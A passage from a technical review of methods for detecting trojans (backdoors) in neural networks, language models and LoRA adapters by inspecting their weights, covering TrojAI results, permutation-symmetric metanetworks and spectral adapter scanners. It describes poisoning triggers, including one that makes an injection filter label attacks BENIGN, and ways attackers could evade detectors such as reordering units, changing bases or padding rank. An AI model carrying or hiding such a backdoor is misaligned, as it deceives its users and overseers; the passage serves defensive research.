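The most consistent pattern across rounds is that well-trained models are harder to judge. In Round 15, accuracy was 78% for models with a low training loss and 91% for the rest. In Round 6, it was 84% for models with high training accuracy and 91% for the others. Round 9 is a partial exception, since models that did worse on clean test data were slightly harder to judge. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for inspectors, because a competent attacker would deliver a well-trained model. It would also mean that a reference population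 of hastily trained models makes a detector look better than it is.

### Weaker trojans

NIST accepted a trojaned model into Round 15 only if the trojan worked reliably, but an attacker may accept a less reliable one. If thousands of people use a model, a trojan that works one time in four may be enough, and it might leave a fainter trace in the weights.

A team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tested this with models that NIST had trained for the round but rejected. The measure of both model quality and trojan success was F1, which for question answering reflects how much the model's answer overlaps with the expected one. On ordinary questions, the rejected models scored above 0.75, as the official ones did. On triggered questions, where the expected answer is the attacker's, most rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4 and none scored above 0.6, while official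 models had to exceed 0.75.

The team then ran every program submitted by March 2024 on these models and on the clean models from the official test set. The median program's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. Programs that did well on strong trojans did not see their scores fall noticeably more than the others, so they had not simply learned to recognise trojans that work well.

This is encouraging because it means that weakening a trojan is not an easy way to hide it in this kind of model. It also suggests that many detectors respond to the effects of training on poisoned data, whether or not the model learned the trojan. The test did not measure whether these detectors would flag clean models trained on triggers paired with correct answers.

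### The final-layer signature and its failure on code models

In 2021, a team at the University of California, San Diego proposed a sign common to all trojans, which an inspector could check for without any labelled models. The team based it on image classifiers from TrojAI. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class. In many image networks, the inputs to this layer can't be negative, so a positive weight can only raise the score of its class. A trojan has to push every kind of image into the attacker's class, and the easiest way to do this is to add positive weights to that class's row, which should make the row's sum unusually large.

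The team checks for this with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. If five classes have row sums of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 4.0, then Q = 2.5/3.0, or 0.83. The usual cut-off for five values is 0.71, so the inspector would suspect a trojan that targets the fifth class. The calculation takes almost no time and doesn't require a base model. However, Reese and colleagues note that labelled models help set the threshold, because natural variation in row sums differs between architectures.

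Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same signature in transformers that classify computer code. They used nine pretrained models: CodeBERT, PLBART, three sizes of CodeT5 and four versions of CodeT5+. Some of the classifiers built on these models detect vulnerable code, and others detect whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The trigger was either a line of code with no effect or a renamed variable, and it appeared in 2–5% of the training examples. A trojaned classifier would then label vulnerable code as safe if the code contained the trigger.

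The Q-test can't be used on these classifiers because they have only two classes. With two values, the gap equals the range, so Q is always 1. Hussain and colleagues instead plotted the distribution of the weights in each row and looked for a shift to the right in the row for the attacker's class. They found none in any of the 27 trojaned models they had fully fine-tuned, although most of the trojans worked well. The ASR was 97–100% for comparing code, 93–99% for vulnerable code with a renamed variable, and 43–87% for vulnerable code with an inserted line.

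They then made the test easier by freezing all the pretrained weights and training only the classifier layer, which forced the trojan into the part they were inspecting. Four such models, with renamed variables as the trigger, had an ASR of 61–74%, but the plots still showed no major shift. However, the models were only about 55% accurate, so their final layers had not learned much of the ordinary task either.

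Hussain and colleagues offer two reasons for the failure. Code models are larger than the image models in the original work, so the trojan may be spread over more weights. The triggers are also subtler than an image filter and may require only tiny changes to the weights, which matter only when the trigger is present. The first reason doesn't explain the failure on the frozen models, where the trojan could only be in the weights left unfrozen.

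A third reason, which seems at least as important, is that the argument for the signature depends on the features never being negative, while classifier heads on transformers commonly receive features of either sign. A positive weight on a negative feature lowers the score, so a trojan can work just as well through a mixture of positive and negative weights, without increasing the row's sum. If this is right, the signature should also be missing from most BERT-style text classifiers, however small.

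Hussain and colleagues' result is narrower than their title suggests, because they judged each model by eye from one plot of one layer. They did not train a meta-classifier on labelled code models, and their collection has too few models of each architecture to try it. The linear classifier's success in Round 15 shows that transformer weights can contain evidence of a trojan that no plot of the final layer would reveal. An inspector can still compute the row sums, since this takes almost no effort, but should not treat a normal result as a sign that a transformer is clean.

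## Classifiers that ignore the order of hidden units

The linear classifier requires hidden units to be in the same order in every model. Models trained from different random initializations have their units in different orders, and an attacker can reorder the units in any model.

### One function, many lists of weights

Reordering the hidden units of a feed-forward layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the layer's output for any input. This property is called permutation symmetry. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. Unit A computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), unit B computes max(0, x₂), and the layer's output is 3A − B. If the incoming weights are listed before the outgoing weights, the list is (2, −1, 0, 1, 3, −1) when A comes first and (0, 1, 2, −1, −1, 3) when B comes first. The two lists differ in all six positions, but they describe the same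 function.

A classifier that takes the six numbers in order treats these as two different models, and can learn otherwise only from training examples. Two units have two orderings, but each feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, has 3,072 hidden units, which can be ordered in more than 10^9000 ways.

Adding transformed copies of each model to the training set covers a negligible share of these. In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary network on flattened weights with and without such copies. The copies made the results slightly worse on both of their tasks that involved judging a whole model.

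### The symmetries of a transformer

Transformers have further symmetries because their attention layers divide the work among several heads. Each head has its own Q, K and V matrices and its own share of O, and the layer adds up the heads' results. With vectors written as rows, an attacker can make these changes without affecting what the layer computes:

- Reorder the feed-forward units, moving the columns of the first matrix and the rows of the second together.
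- Reorder the heads, since the order of the terms does not affect a sum. The 12 heads in each layer of GPT-2 Small have about 479 million orderings.
- Change the basis inside a head. The attention scores depend on Q and K only through the product QKᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, the inspector would get the same product from QM and K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, because QM·M⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ. In the same way, VN and N⁻¹O have the same product as V and O. The simplest case is to double every entry of Q and halve every entry of K.

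*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proves that the only symmetries of an attention layer are reorderings of its heads and changes of basis. The proof assumes that no two heads compute the same scores and that every head uses all of its dimensions, which is almost always true in practice. A whole language model has more symmetries: as Wolanowsky and colleagues show, the entries of the residual stream can also be reordered if every matrix that reads or writes them is reordered to match, and normalisation layers allow some rescaling.

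Many current language models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. In these models, only changes of basis that commute with the rotations preserve the attention scores. This rules out most changes for Q and K but none for V and O.

Changes of basis also affect the simple weight statistics that many TrojAI teams used. Reordering units doesn't change a matrix's norm, histogram or singular values, but doubling Q and halving K changes all three, so an attacker could shift these features without changing the model's outputs. The singular values of QKᵀ and VO stay the same under both kinds of change, and an inspector can compute them for each head.

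### Sorting each tensor

Huster and colleagues tried simply sorting each tensor's values in increasing order before classifying. In the two-unit example, the incoming weights become (−1, 0, 1, 2) and the outgoing weights (−1, 3), whichever unit comes first. Sorting keeps only a very detailed description of how the values in each tensor are distributed, so it erases which weights belong to the same unit. If the incoming weights −1 and 1 swapped places, the layer would compute something else, but its sorted lists would be the same.

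Reese and colleagues report the effect on image classifiers. The models trained from random initialization come from a 2022 public competition, with 250 labelled models per task. The pretrained ones come from TrojAI's Round 11.

| Models | Starting weights | ROC-AUC unsorted | ROC-AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, road signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
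| ResNet-18, 10 kinds of object | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-18, 100 kinds of object | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, Round 11 | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet, Round 11 | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| MobileNet, Round 11 | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Sorting helps when models are trained from random initial weights, because the same position then means something different in each model. When models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, each weight moves only slightly, so hidden unit 417 of one model still responds to nearly the same patterns as unit 417 of another. If planting a trojan tends to strengthen a particular connection of that unit, a classifier can learn to check that one weight when the weights are unsorted, but sorting mixes it in with thousands of others.

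The table makes the loss in ROC-AUC from sorting on pretrained models look more certain than it is. For Round 11 as a whole, Reese and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 0.99 for both the same sorted classifier and the unsorted one. That would be impossible if the lower figures for the separate architectures came from the same test, and their report does not explain the difference.

The question-answering models of Round 15 are the only text models in these results. Huster and colleagues' program ran with several combinations of settings, though not every sorted version has an unsorted counterpart:

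| Base model subtracted | Weights normalised | ROC-AUC unsorted | ROC-AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Tensor by tensor | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Yes | Across the whole model | – | 0.95 |
| No | Tensor by tensor | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| No | Not at all | – | 0.83 |

Sorting lowered the score by 0.16 in one setting and did not lower it in another. The normalisation probably contributed to the score of 0.95. Dividing the whole model by a single number preserves the information about which tensors moved furthest from the base, even after sorting, whereas dividing each tensor by its own spread removes it.

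The last two rows are relevant to an inspector who expects deliberate reordering. Subtracting the base from a reordered model before sorting would pair unrelated weights, so the scores of 0.81 and 0.95 would probably drop. The score of 0.91 should stay about the same, because reordering does not change which values a tensor contains.

Huster and colleagues also trained 400 small networks, none of them transformers, from random starts to recognise clothing, with a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. The classifier that used sorting had a ROC-AUC above 0.95 with only 20 training models, and up to 0.99 when the training and test models had different triggers.

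### SRI's symmetric networks

Sorting discards everything about how a matrix's rows and columns relate to each other. A team at SRI looked for classifiers that keep more of this structure and still ignore order. Reese and colleagues set out the idea with a function of three inputs, f(x₀, x₁, x₂), that must give the same answer when the inputs change places. A Taylor series writes such a function as a sum of powers of its inputs:

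f = a + b₀x₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + c₀₀x₀² + c₀₁x₀x₁ + … + c₂₂x₂² + …

Up to the second power, it has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 coefficients. Now swap x₀ and x₁. The function has to stay the same for all inputs, and a function has only one Taylor series, so the coefficients before and after the swap must match. This gives b₀ = b₁ and c₀₀ = c₁₁. The other swaps make all three b's equal, all three coefficients of squares equal (call them c), and all six coefficients of mixed products equal (call them d). The function becomes

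f = a + b·Σx + (c − d)·Σx² + d·(Σx)² + …

The last term works because (Σx)² contains every square once and every mixed product in both orders. For the inputs 1, 2 and 4, Σx is 7, Σx² is 21 and (Σx)² is 49. The mixed products make up the remaining 28. Reordering the inputs doesn't change these sums.

The symmetry reduces the function's free coefficients from 13 to four. With 1,000 inputs it would still have four, while a function without the symmetry would have 1,001,001. A classifier with fewer coefficients needs fewer labelled models for training, which is the main advantage for trojan detection.

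A weight matrix X is harder to handle because its rows and columns can be reordered independently. The same reasoning leads to a short list of permitted operations, including averages along a row or column, products of matching entries, and the triple product XXᵀX, which cubes each singular value of X and leaves its singular vectors unchanged. SRI's networks alternate such operations with ordinary trained layers, then average over rows and columns so that the output doesn't depend on their order.

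The team mostly applied the idea to summaries of the weights. Its Round 9 entry, the histogram-based detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.77, ignored only the order of the layers, so that score doesn't measure how well the matrix network works on transformers.

SRI tested the raw-matrix network in only one round, on small classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. It scored 0.80, against 0.67 for the histogram version, so a trained network can extract more from the weights than a histogram contains. The network needed too much memory for wider use. Ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit in a graphics card's 24 GB. The weights would take up only 40 MB, but the network computes a vector of features for every weight and has to store these vectors at each stage. The layers of GPT-2 Small contain about 85 million weights, more than eight times as many as those ten layers.

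Reese and colleagues acknowledge that these entries often did not place first in their rounds. They suspect that histograms hold too little information and that layer order matters. SRI had ignored layer order, hoping its detectors would transfer to new architectures.

### Networks that take other networks as input

Research on networks that take other networks' weights as input, often called metanetworks, began mostly outside security. *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco, Alex and colleagues, 2023) was an early exception. Langosco and colleagues trained a "meta-model" on about 4,000 clean and trojaned convolutional image classifiers, which had been trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The meta-model was more than 99% accurate when the test models had the same kinds of trigger as the training models. They claim only "some success" on other kinds of trigger,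 and they did not test transformers.

Tran and colleagues designed a neural functional network for transformers, which is a metanetwork with the symmetries built into its layers. Its intermediate layers are equivariant, so reordering the input weights reorders each layer's output in the same way. The final layer is invariant, so reordering the weights does not change its output. It adds up the entries of QKᵀ and VO over all heads and combines them with weighted sums of the feed-forward weights. It has no separate terms for Q or K, because a change of basis can change them without changing the model's output.

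Tran and colleagues tested their method on about 126,000 small transformers, half of which classified handwritten digits and half news stories. The method had to rank the models by accuracy from their weights alone. On the news models, it achieved a Kendall's τ (a rank correlation with a maximum of 1) of 0.910, compared with 0.879 for an ordinary network on flattened weights. The gain is modest, perhaps because tens of thousands of examples can partly make up for the ordinary network's lack of built-in symmetry. They did not test trojan detection.

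Their design is tied to one architecture and quickly becomes computationally demanding. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (2023) takes a more flexible approach and treats a network as a graph, with a node for each unit and an edge for each weight. In each round of "message passing", every node updates its features using those of its neighbours and the weights on the connecting edges. The order in which the nodes are listed has no effect, and the same metanetwork can process models of different widths and depths.

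Early graphs represented attention incorrectly. For example, they treated dimensions of different heads as interchangeable, although swapping them changes what the model computes. Wolanowsky and colleagues corrected this with two graphs. Their exact graph replaces Q and K with the product QKᵀ, and V and O with VO, so it accounts for every change of basis. For a head of GPT-2 Small, this turns the 98,304 weights in Q and K into 589,824 edges. Their smaller graph has one edge per weight and accounts only for reorderings.

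Their test closest to trojan detection used 4,000 language models with 3 to 5 million parameters, all trained on Shakespeare. Half had received further LoRA training on Wikipedia in a random selection of their matrices, and the metanetwork had to pick these out without seeing the original weights. The exact graph had a ROC-AUC of 0.956, the version that needs less computation 0.950 and the older graph 0.936, while ordinary networks on flattened weights reached at most 0.624. Most of the improvement therefore came from ignoring the order of hidden units, and also ignoring changes of basis added at most 0.02. The task is easier than finding a trojan, because any sign of further training is enough, and an inspector who had the original weights could solve it by subtracting them.

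### Scaling up, and the trojan tests so far

Graphs with a node for every unit soon need too much memory, as SRI's matrix network did. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, tried to process vision transformers with about 21 million parameters. Each one became a graph with 46,951 nodes and nearly 20 million edges, and two rounds of message passing did not fit on a 64 GB card. They instead run one round on the full graph and then merge all the units of each head or layer into a single node. The merged graph of layers has 88 nodes and 123 edges, so further processing takes almost no memory or compute. They built collections of models with up to 86 million parameters, but they say billion-parameter models remain a challenge.

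Their trojan test used ResNet-18 image classifiers, with 200 trojaned models for each of three attacks. They compared their method with a graph metanetwork that does not merge nodes and with a small network that sees only simple statistics of each layer:

| Trigger | Layer statistics | Graph without merging | Graph with merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 0.986 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
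| Faint overlaid image (Blended) | 0.999 | 0.454 | 0.999 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.997 | 0.553 | 1.000 |

The graph with merging and the statistics both ranked the models almost perfectly, but the statistics needed only a fraction of the computation. The statistics did worse at the threshold that Kalogeropoulos and colleagues used, missing 22% of the models with a patch trigger. The column for merging shows the better of two versions. The other version, which processed the merged graph more simply, scored 0.896 on patch triggers, below the statistics. Nobody has shown that the methods would rank the same way on transformers.

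Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, compress the graph in another way. They use one node for each set of matrix dimensions that must be reordered together, which reduces GPT-2 Small from about 84,000 nodes to 301. Software derives the graph from the model's code, so nobody has to work out the symmetries of each new architecture by hand. They ran complete training steps on GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) using one 80 GB card. The method still computes features for every weight, so its memory use grows with model size. Their tests on 1,200 transformers with 100 architectures measured how well it ranks models by performance, not whether it finds trojans.

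One recent paper, *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), tests trojan detection on transformers, but its detector has no built-in symmetry. The detector is a 3-billion-parameter language model trained to read the matrices of tiny one-layer transformers row by row and answer questions such as whether a model has dead neurons. The transformers used for training had harmless defects but no trojans. Kabra and colleagues then used the detector's answers to calculate a suspicion score for each of 100 new models, half of them trojaned.

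The ROC-AUC was 0.93 for ordinary trojans with the trigger in the first position, and 0.81 for a mixture that included weakened and disguised ones. At the threshold that caught 94% of the ordinary trojans, the method also flagged 20% of clean models. A detector that needs no trojaned examples would be very useful, but this one was tested on transformers with only about 2,000 parameters. Kabra and colleagues expect the approach to become impractical beyond a few million parameters, because the list of weights would no longer fit into the language model's input.

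### When the symmetry is worth handling

If the suspect model and all the labelled examples come from the same base model and have kept its order of hidden units, an inspector should preserve that order in the classifier's input. The linear classifier's score of 0.97 on Round 15 depended on the order, and no symmetric network has matched that score on text models.

If an attacker reorders a fine-tuned model's units, the inspector can probably restore the order by matching them with the base model's units, so a symmetric network is still unnecessary. If the attacker changes the basis, the inspector can match up the attention heads and subtract the base's QKᵀ and VO from the suspect's. Both steps take far less work than training a metanetwork, though none of these studies measured how well trojan detection works afterwards.

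A symmetric classifier is much easier to justify when the models have no common base, because their hidden units then have no shared order and no reference to be matched to. Sorted tensors and layer statistics are worth trying first, since they take little compute and did well on the image models. A graph metanetwork is worth training if these simpler methods fail on held-out models and the models are small enough to produce in the hundreds. Large language models rarely lack a common base, because almost everyone starts from a public one and training hundreds from scratch would cost too much.

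Adapters are the exception because their symmetry arises even when every example has the same base. For any invertible matrix R, the pairs (B, A) and (BR, R⁻¹A) give the same update BA, so two adapters can have identical effects but store entirely different numbers. The base fixes the order of the units, so a classifier only has to handle this change of basis.

*Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) handles it with a network called GL-net. GL-net multiplies B from the left and A from the right by trained matrices, which shrinks B to about 32 rows and A to about 32 columns. It then passes their product, in which R cancels out, to an ordinary network. In the paper's timings, preparing an adapter took less than a second even for a base model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), although each adapter changed only one matrix per layer.

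The benefit was large on 3,900 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, each trained on photographs of one celebrity. GL-net predicted features of the celebrity's appearance with 91.3% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for an ordinary network given the raw entries of B and A. Using the singular values of BA, which R also leaves unchanged, gave 77.3%. Singular values omit a lot of information about the update. For example, they stay the same when the sign of the whole update is reversed.

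Putterman and colleagues did not test trojan detection, but their results on 2,000 adapters for the language model Qwen2 1.5B suggest it could be difficult. GL-net predicted an adapter's accuracy on science questions almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.987. It was right only 60.5% of the time when predicting which of 19 sources had supplied the training questions, a task more like trojan detection because it depends on what the training data contained. The best method on that task, an ordinary network that read every entry of BA, was right 62.5% of the time.

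## Scanning LoRA adapters and other small add-on modules

LoRA adapters suit weight analysis better than full generative models do, because an adapter file is itself the weight difference from the base model and training labelled examples takes little compute. The supplier also has to name the base model, since an adapter is useless without it.

Hugging Face hosted more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024, according to *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024). By May 2026, public hubs held hundreds of thousands, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026).

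### The spectrum of an adapter

A LoRA adapter adds (α/r)BA to a matrix of the base model, where r is the rank and α is a scale setting in the adapter's configuration file. Most scanners use the singular values of BA. Unlike the raw entries of B and A, these are always the same when the product is the same.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, BA has 16.8 million entries, but the inspector can find its singular values without computing them:

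1. Split B into Q_B R_B, where the columns of Q_B are perpendicular and have length 1, and R_B is an r by r matrix. This is a QR decomposition.
2. Split the transpose of A in the same way, Aᵀ = Q_A R_A.
3. Substitute both into the product, which gives BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ.
4. Compute the singular values of the r by r matrix R_B R_Aᵀ.

Q_B and Q_A change directions but not sizes, so BA has the same nonzero singular values as R_B R_Aᵀ. For a rank-16 adapter, the inspector only has to decompose a 16 by 16 matrix.

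The next step is to measure how concentrated the update is. Each singular value σᵢ has a share pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ) of the total. The top share is p₁, and the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ).

The entropy is highest when all the singular values are equal, and e^H is roughly the number of directions that matter. Two invented rank-4 updates show the difference:

| Singular values | Top share | Entropy H | e^H |
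|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.36 | 3.9 |
| 2.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.1 |

The totals are nearly the same, 3.0 and 3.1, but one direction dominates the second update. Changing α would multiply all four values by the same number, which changes the update's size but not its top share or entropy.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect trojaned adapters to resemble the second row, because a trojan often links one trigger to one response, and this simple rule can dominate the update. A harmless adapter trained on a very simple task might look the same, so the inspector needs clean adapters for comparison.

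The evidence for this idea is mixed. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' adapters, top share and entropy separated clean from trojaned adapters with an average ROC-AUC of 0.75 to 0.83, compared with only 0.57 to 0.61 for the overall size of the update. Lelle instead found that measures of size worked best, while several measures of concentration scored only 0.52 to 0.64.

Lelle goes too far in calling the idea "decisively rejected". In the same experiment, the average entropy of the feed-forward updates was lower in trojaned adapters, as the idea predicts, with a ROC-AUC of 0.917. The two studies also used different kinds of adapters. Lelle's modified the attention and feed-forward matrices in every layer, while those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues apparently modified only the attention matrices of a single layer.

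### Near-perfect scores on familiar trojans

Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and trojaned adapters, with 250 of each in most settings. The base models range from RoBERTa-base to Llama 2 13B. For each trojaned adapter, they poisoned 5% of the training examples. The triggers include rare words such as "cf", a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure and a biblical style. Depending on the task, the trojan makes the model output a wrong label, the word "idiot" or toxic text.

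Their detector, PEFTGuard, computes BA in full for the Q and V projections of every layer and stacks the results, rather than using singular values. For Llama 2 7B, the stack has 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A convolutional layer condenses the stack by applying the same small filters across each matrix, and ordinary neural-network layers then classify the adapter. BA has the same shape whatever the rank, so one classifier can take adapters of different ranks.

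Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on 80% of the adapters in each setting and tested it on the rest. On adapters for Llama 2 7B, it was at least 98% accurate for all 11 combinations of dataset and trigger. It did equally well on adapters for six other base models. Trained on only 100 labelled adapters, it was still 97% accurate.

In these tests, PEFTGuard was more accurate than two methods that run the model, PICCOLO and MNTD. MNTD is a meta-classifier that labels a model based on its responses to a set of queries. On sentiment adapters for RoBERTa with a sentence as the trigger, PEFTGuard was 99% accurate, MNTD 88% and PICCOLO 76%. On adapters that generate toxic text, PEFTGuard was 100% accurate and MNTD only 51%.

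The detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues uses far less information. It computes five numbers for each of the Q, K, V and O updates in layer 21: the largest singular value, the norm, the top share, the entropy, and the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme. A logistic regression turns these 20 numbers into a probability.

Each of three model families (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B) had its own detector, trained on 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters. A fifth of these adapters were used to choose the threshold. Each detector then correctly classified all 100 new adapters, 50 clean and 50 trojaned.

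The combination of the 20 numbers matters more than any one of them, and the useful ones differ between model families. Kurtosis alone had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on Llama but only 0.79 on Gemma. The Qwen detector relied most on the V projection, and the Gemma detector on Q and V. The layer mattered more than the rank. On a combined measure of separability from 0 to 1, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 only 0.07. Ranks from 8 to 32 at layer 21 scored between 0.61 and 0.79.

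The perfect score has two limitations. First, the test included only 50 clean adapters, so even with no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%, which would be a serious problem on a large hub. Second, the calibration and test adapters had the same two types of trigger, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The test therefore measured how well the detectors recognise new copies of known trojans, which is easier than finding an unfamiliar one.

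The same study also tried to read the planted response from the weights, much as Petrowitsch and colleagues did with full fine-tunes. It translated the strongest direction of the O update in layer 21 into tokens and looked for words related to "HACK" among the top 20. A clean adapter had no such words and counted as rank 21. The average rank was 20.4 when 1% of the training data was poisoned, 9.6 at 3% and 4.8 at 5%. The detector therefore caught weak trojans whose response usually could not be read this way.

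### Triggers the detector has not seen

Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard on unfamiliar triggers, using adapters that classify news stories. Each column below is a version of PEFTGuard trained on one type of trigger, and each row is the type of trigger it was tested on. The cells give accuracy and ROC-AUC.

| Trigger in test adapters | Trained on fixed sentence | Trained on rare words | Trained on sentence structure | Trained on biblical style |
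|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98% / 0.996 | 50% / 0.670 | 61% / 0.845 | 50% / 0.718 |
| Rare words | 54% / 0.851 | 100% / 1.000 | 57% / 0.828 | 50% / 0.795 |
| Sentence structure | 54% / 0.892 | 50% / 0.722 | 99% / 0.998 | 50% / 0.849 |
| Biblical style | 64% / 0.965 | 50% / 0.662 | 95% / 0.986 | 100% / 1.000 |

Half the test adapters were trojaned, so an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. The detector classified adapters accurately in only one of the 12 transfers to a new trigger, but its ROC-AUC was much better than its accuracy suggests. For example, the version trained on a fixed sentence ranked nearly all the biblical-style trojans above the clean adapters, with a ROC-AUC of 0.965, but its threshold misclassified most adapters of one class. A detector can therefore help decide which adapters to examine first, even when its threshold is wrong.

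Training on several types of trigger helped, along with two changes to the method. The first was contrastive learning, which teaches the classifier to give adapters with the same label similar internal representations. The second was averaging the weights of three trained classifiers. When trained on any three types of trigger, the averaged classifier was 90–95% accurate on the fourth, with a ROC-AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. When the unseen trigger was sentence structure, accuracy was 91% with both changes, 74% without contrastive learning and 68% without averaging.

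*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) is a newer scanner designed to make transfer easier by keeping more structure than 20 numbers but much less than PEFTGuard. For every attention head, it computes 16 spectral features of the Q update, the V update and their sum, including the eight largest singular values, the entropy and the top share. For Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, this gives 49,152 features, which it passes to a logistic regression.

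Z-PEFT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.87 on the same news adapters when the training and test sets used different types of trigger, compared with 0.82 for PEFTGuard. Z-PEFT scored higher in eight of the 12 combinations of trigger types, but its lowest score was 0.60. This comparison used PEFTGuard without the two changes that had improved its transfer.

Pitzalis and colleagues also tested a version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector. Its ROC-AUC was usually between 0.37 and 0.64, and it did poorly even when the training and test triggers matched. The version they describe combines the attention updates and keeps only five numbers from layer 21, so the result does not apply directly to the detector that keeps 20. But it suggests that a few statistics from one layer are not enough for adapters that change every layer.

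### Changes of size, family and rank

Lelle asked whether a single number could replace a trained classifier for detecting trojaned adapters. The adapters turn a chat model into a filter that labels prompts INJECTION (an attempt to hijack an AI system) or BENIGN. A trojaned adapter answers BENIGN whenever the prompt starts with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, adding 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean training examples gave an attack success rate of 100% and left clean accuracy at about 96%.

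For each of the 196 matrices that the adapter changes, Lelle computed

s = ‖BA‖ / √(mn),

where m and n are the matrix's dimensions, so s is the typical size of an entry in the update. The test statistic is the standard deviation of s across the 196 matrices. It is high when some matrices changed much more than others.

On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this statistic had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 for 4 clean and 30 trojaned adapters, but the lowest trojaned value was only about 1% above the highest clean one. On the 7B version, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.65. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70 there, and the best one caught only 9 of 19 trojaned adapters at a threshold with no false alarms.

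| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean / trojaned adapters | 4 / 30 | 4 / 19 | 3 / 3 |
| ROC-AUC, standard deviation of s | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| ROC-AUC, mean of s | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| ROC-AUC, attention-to-feed-forward ratio of s | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation failed, but the mean of s and three other statistics separated the adapters perfectly. This is weak evidence because, with three clean and three trojaned adapters, a statistic unrelated to the trojan has a 1 in 20 chance of giving all the trojaned adapters higher values. Lelle tried 19 statistics, many of them closely related, so several could have succeeded together by luck. An inspector would also need labelled adapters for the new base model to know which statistic to use.

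Rank caused a different problem. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the standard deviation of s separated clean from trojaned adapters perfectly at each of three ranks, but its values rose with rank. A threshold set at rank 16 was useless at the other two:

| Rank | Clean adapters (× 10⁻⁴) | Trojaned adapters (× 10⁻⁴) | Flagged at the rank-16 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | No clean, no trojaned |
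| 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | No clean, all trojaned |
| 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | All clean, all trojaned |

The inspector can read the rank from the configuration file and choose a matching threshold. Counting the nonzero singular values is safer, because an attacker could pad a rank-8 adapter with zeros and declare it as rank 16.

PEFTGuard handles changes of rank much better. A version trained on rank-256 adapters was 96–100% accurate on ranks from 8 to 2,048. It also transferred to three LoRA variants, QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA, with at least 99% accuracy. QLoRA trains on a compressed base model, LoRA+ uses different learning rates for A and B, and DoRA learns the length of each column of the weight matrix separately.

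It failed completely on AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank of each matrix during training. Its ROC-AUC was 0.000, so it scored every trojaned adapter lower than every clean one. The pattern that indicated a trojan in LoRA adapters indicated a clean adapter here. A version of PEFTGuard trained on AdaLoRA was 100% accurate, but the trojaned AdaLoRA adapters had an average ASR of only 11%, so the classifier may have been recognising the effects of poisoned data rather than a working trojan.

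All these detectors have more difficulty when the base model changes. PEFTGuard needs a new classifier whenever the matrix dimensions change. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that an adapter's features depend more on its model family than on whether it has a trojan. The average cosine similarity between adapters was 0.32 within a family and −0.15 across families. Their procedure worked when repeated in three families, but this does not show that a detector trained on one family works on another.

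### The role of the training seed

The collapse on Qwen 2.5 7B was caused by the seed, a number that determines the random choices in a training run. On this model, the standard deviation of s was between 5.73 and 6.00 (× 10⁻⁵) for all of Lelle's adapters with seed 1, and between 6.23 and 6.42 (× 10⁻⁵) for all those with seed 42. Both groups included clean and trojaned adapters, so every clean adapter with seed 42 looked more suspicious than any trojaned adapter with seed 1.

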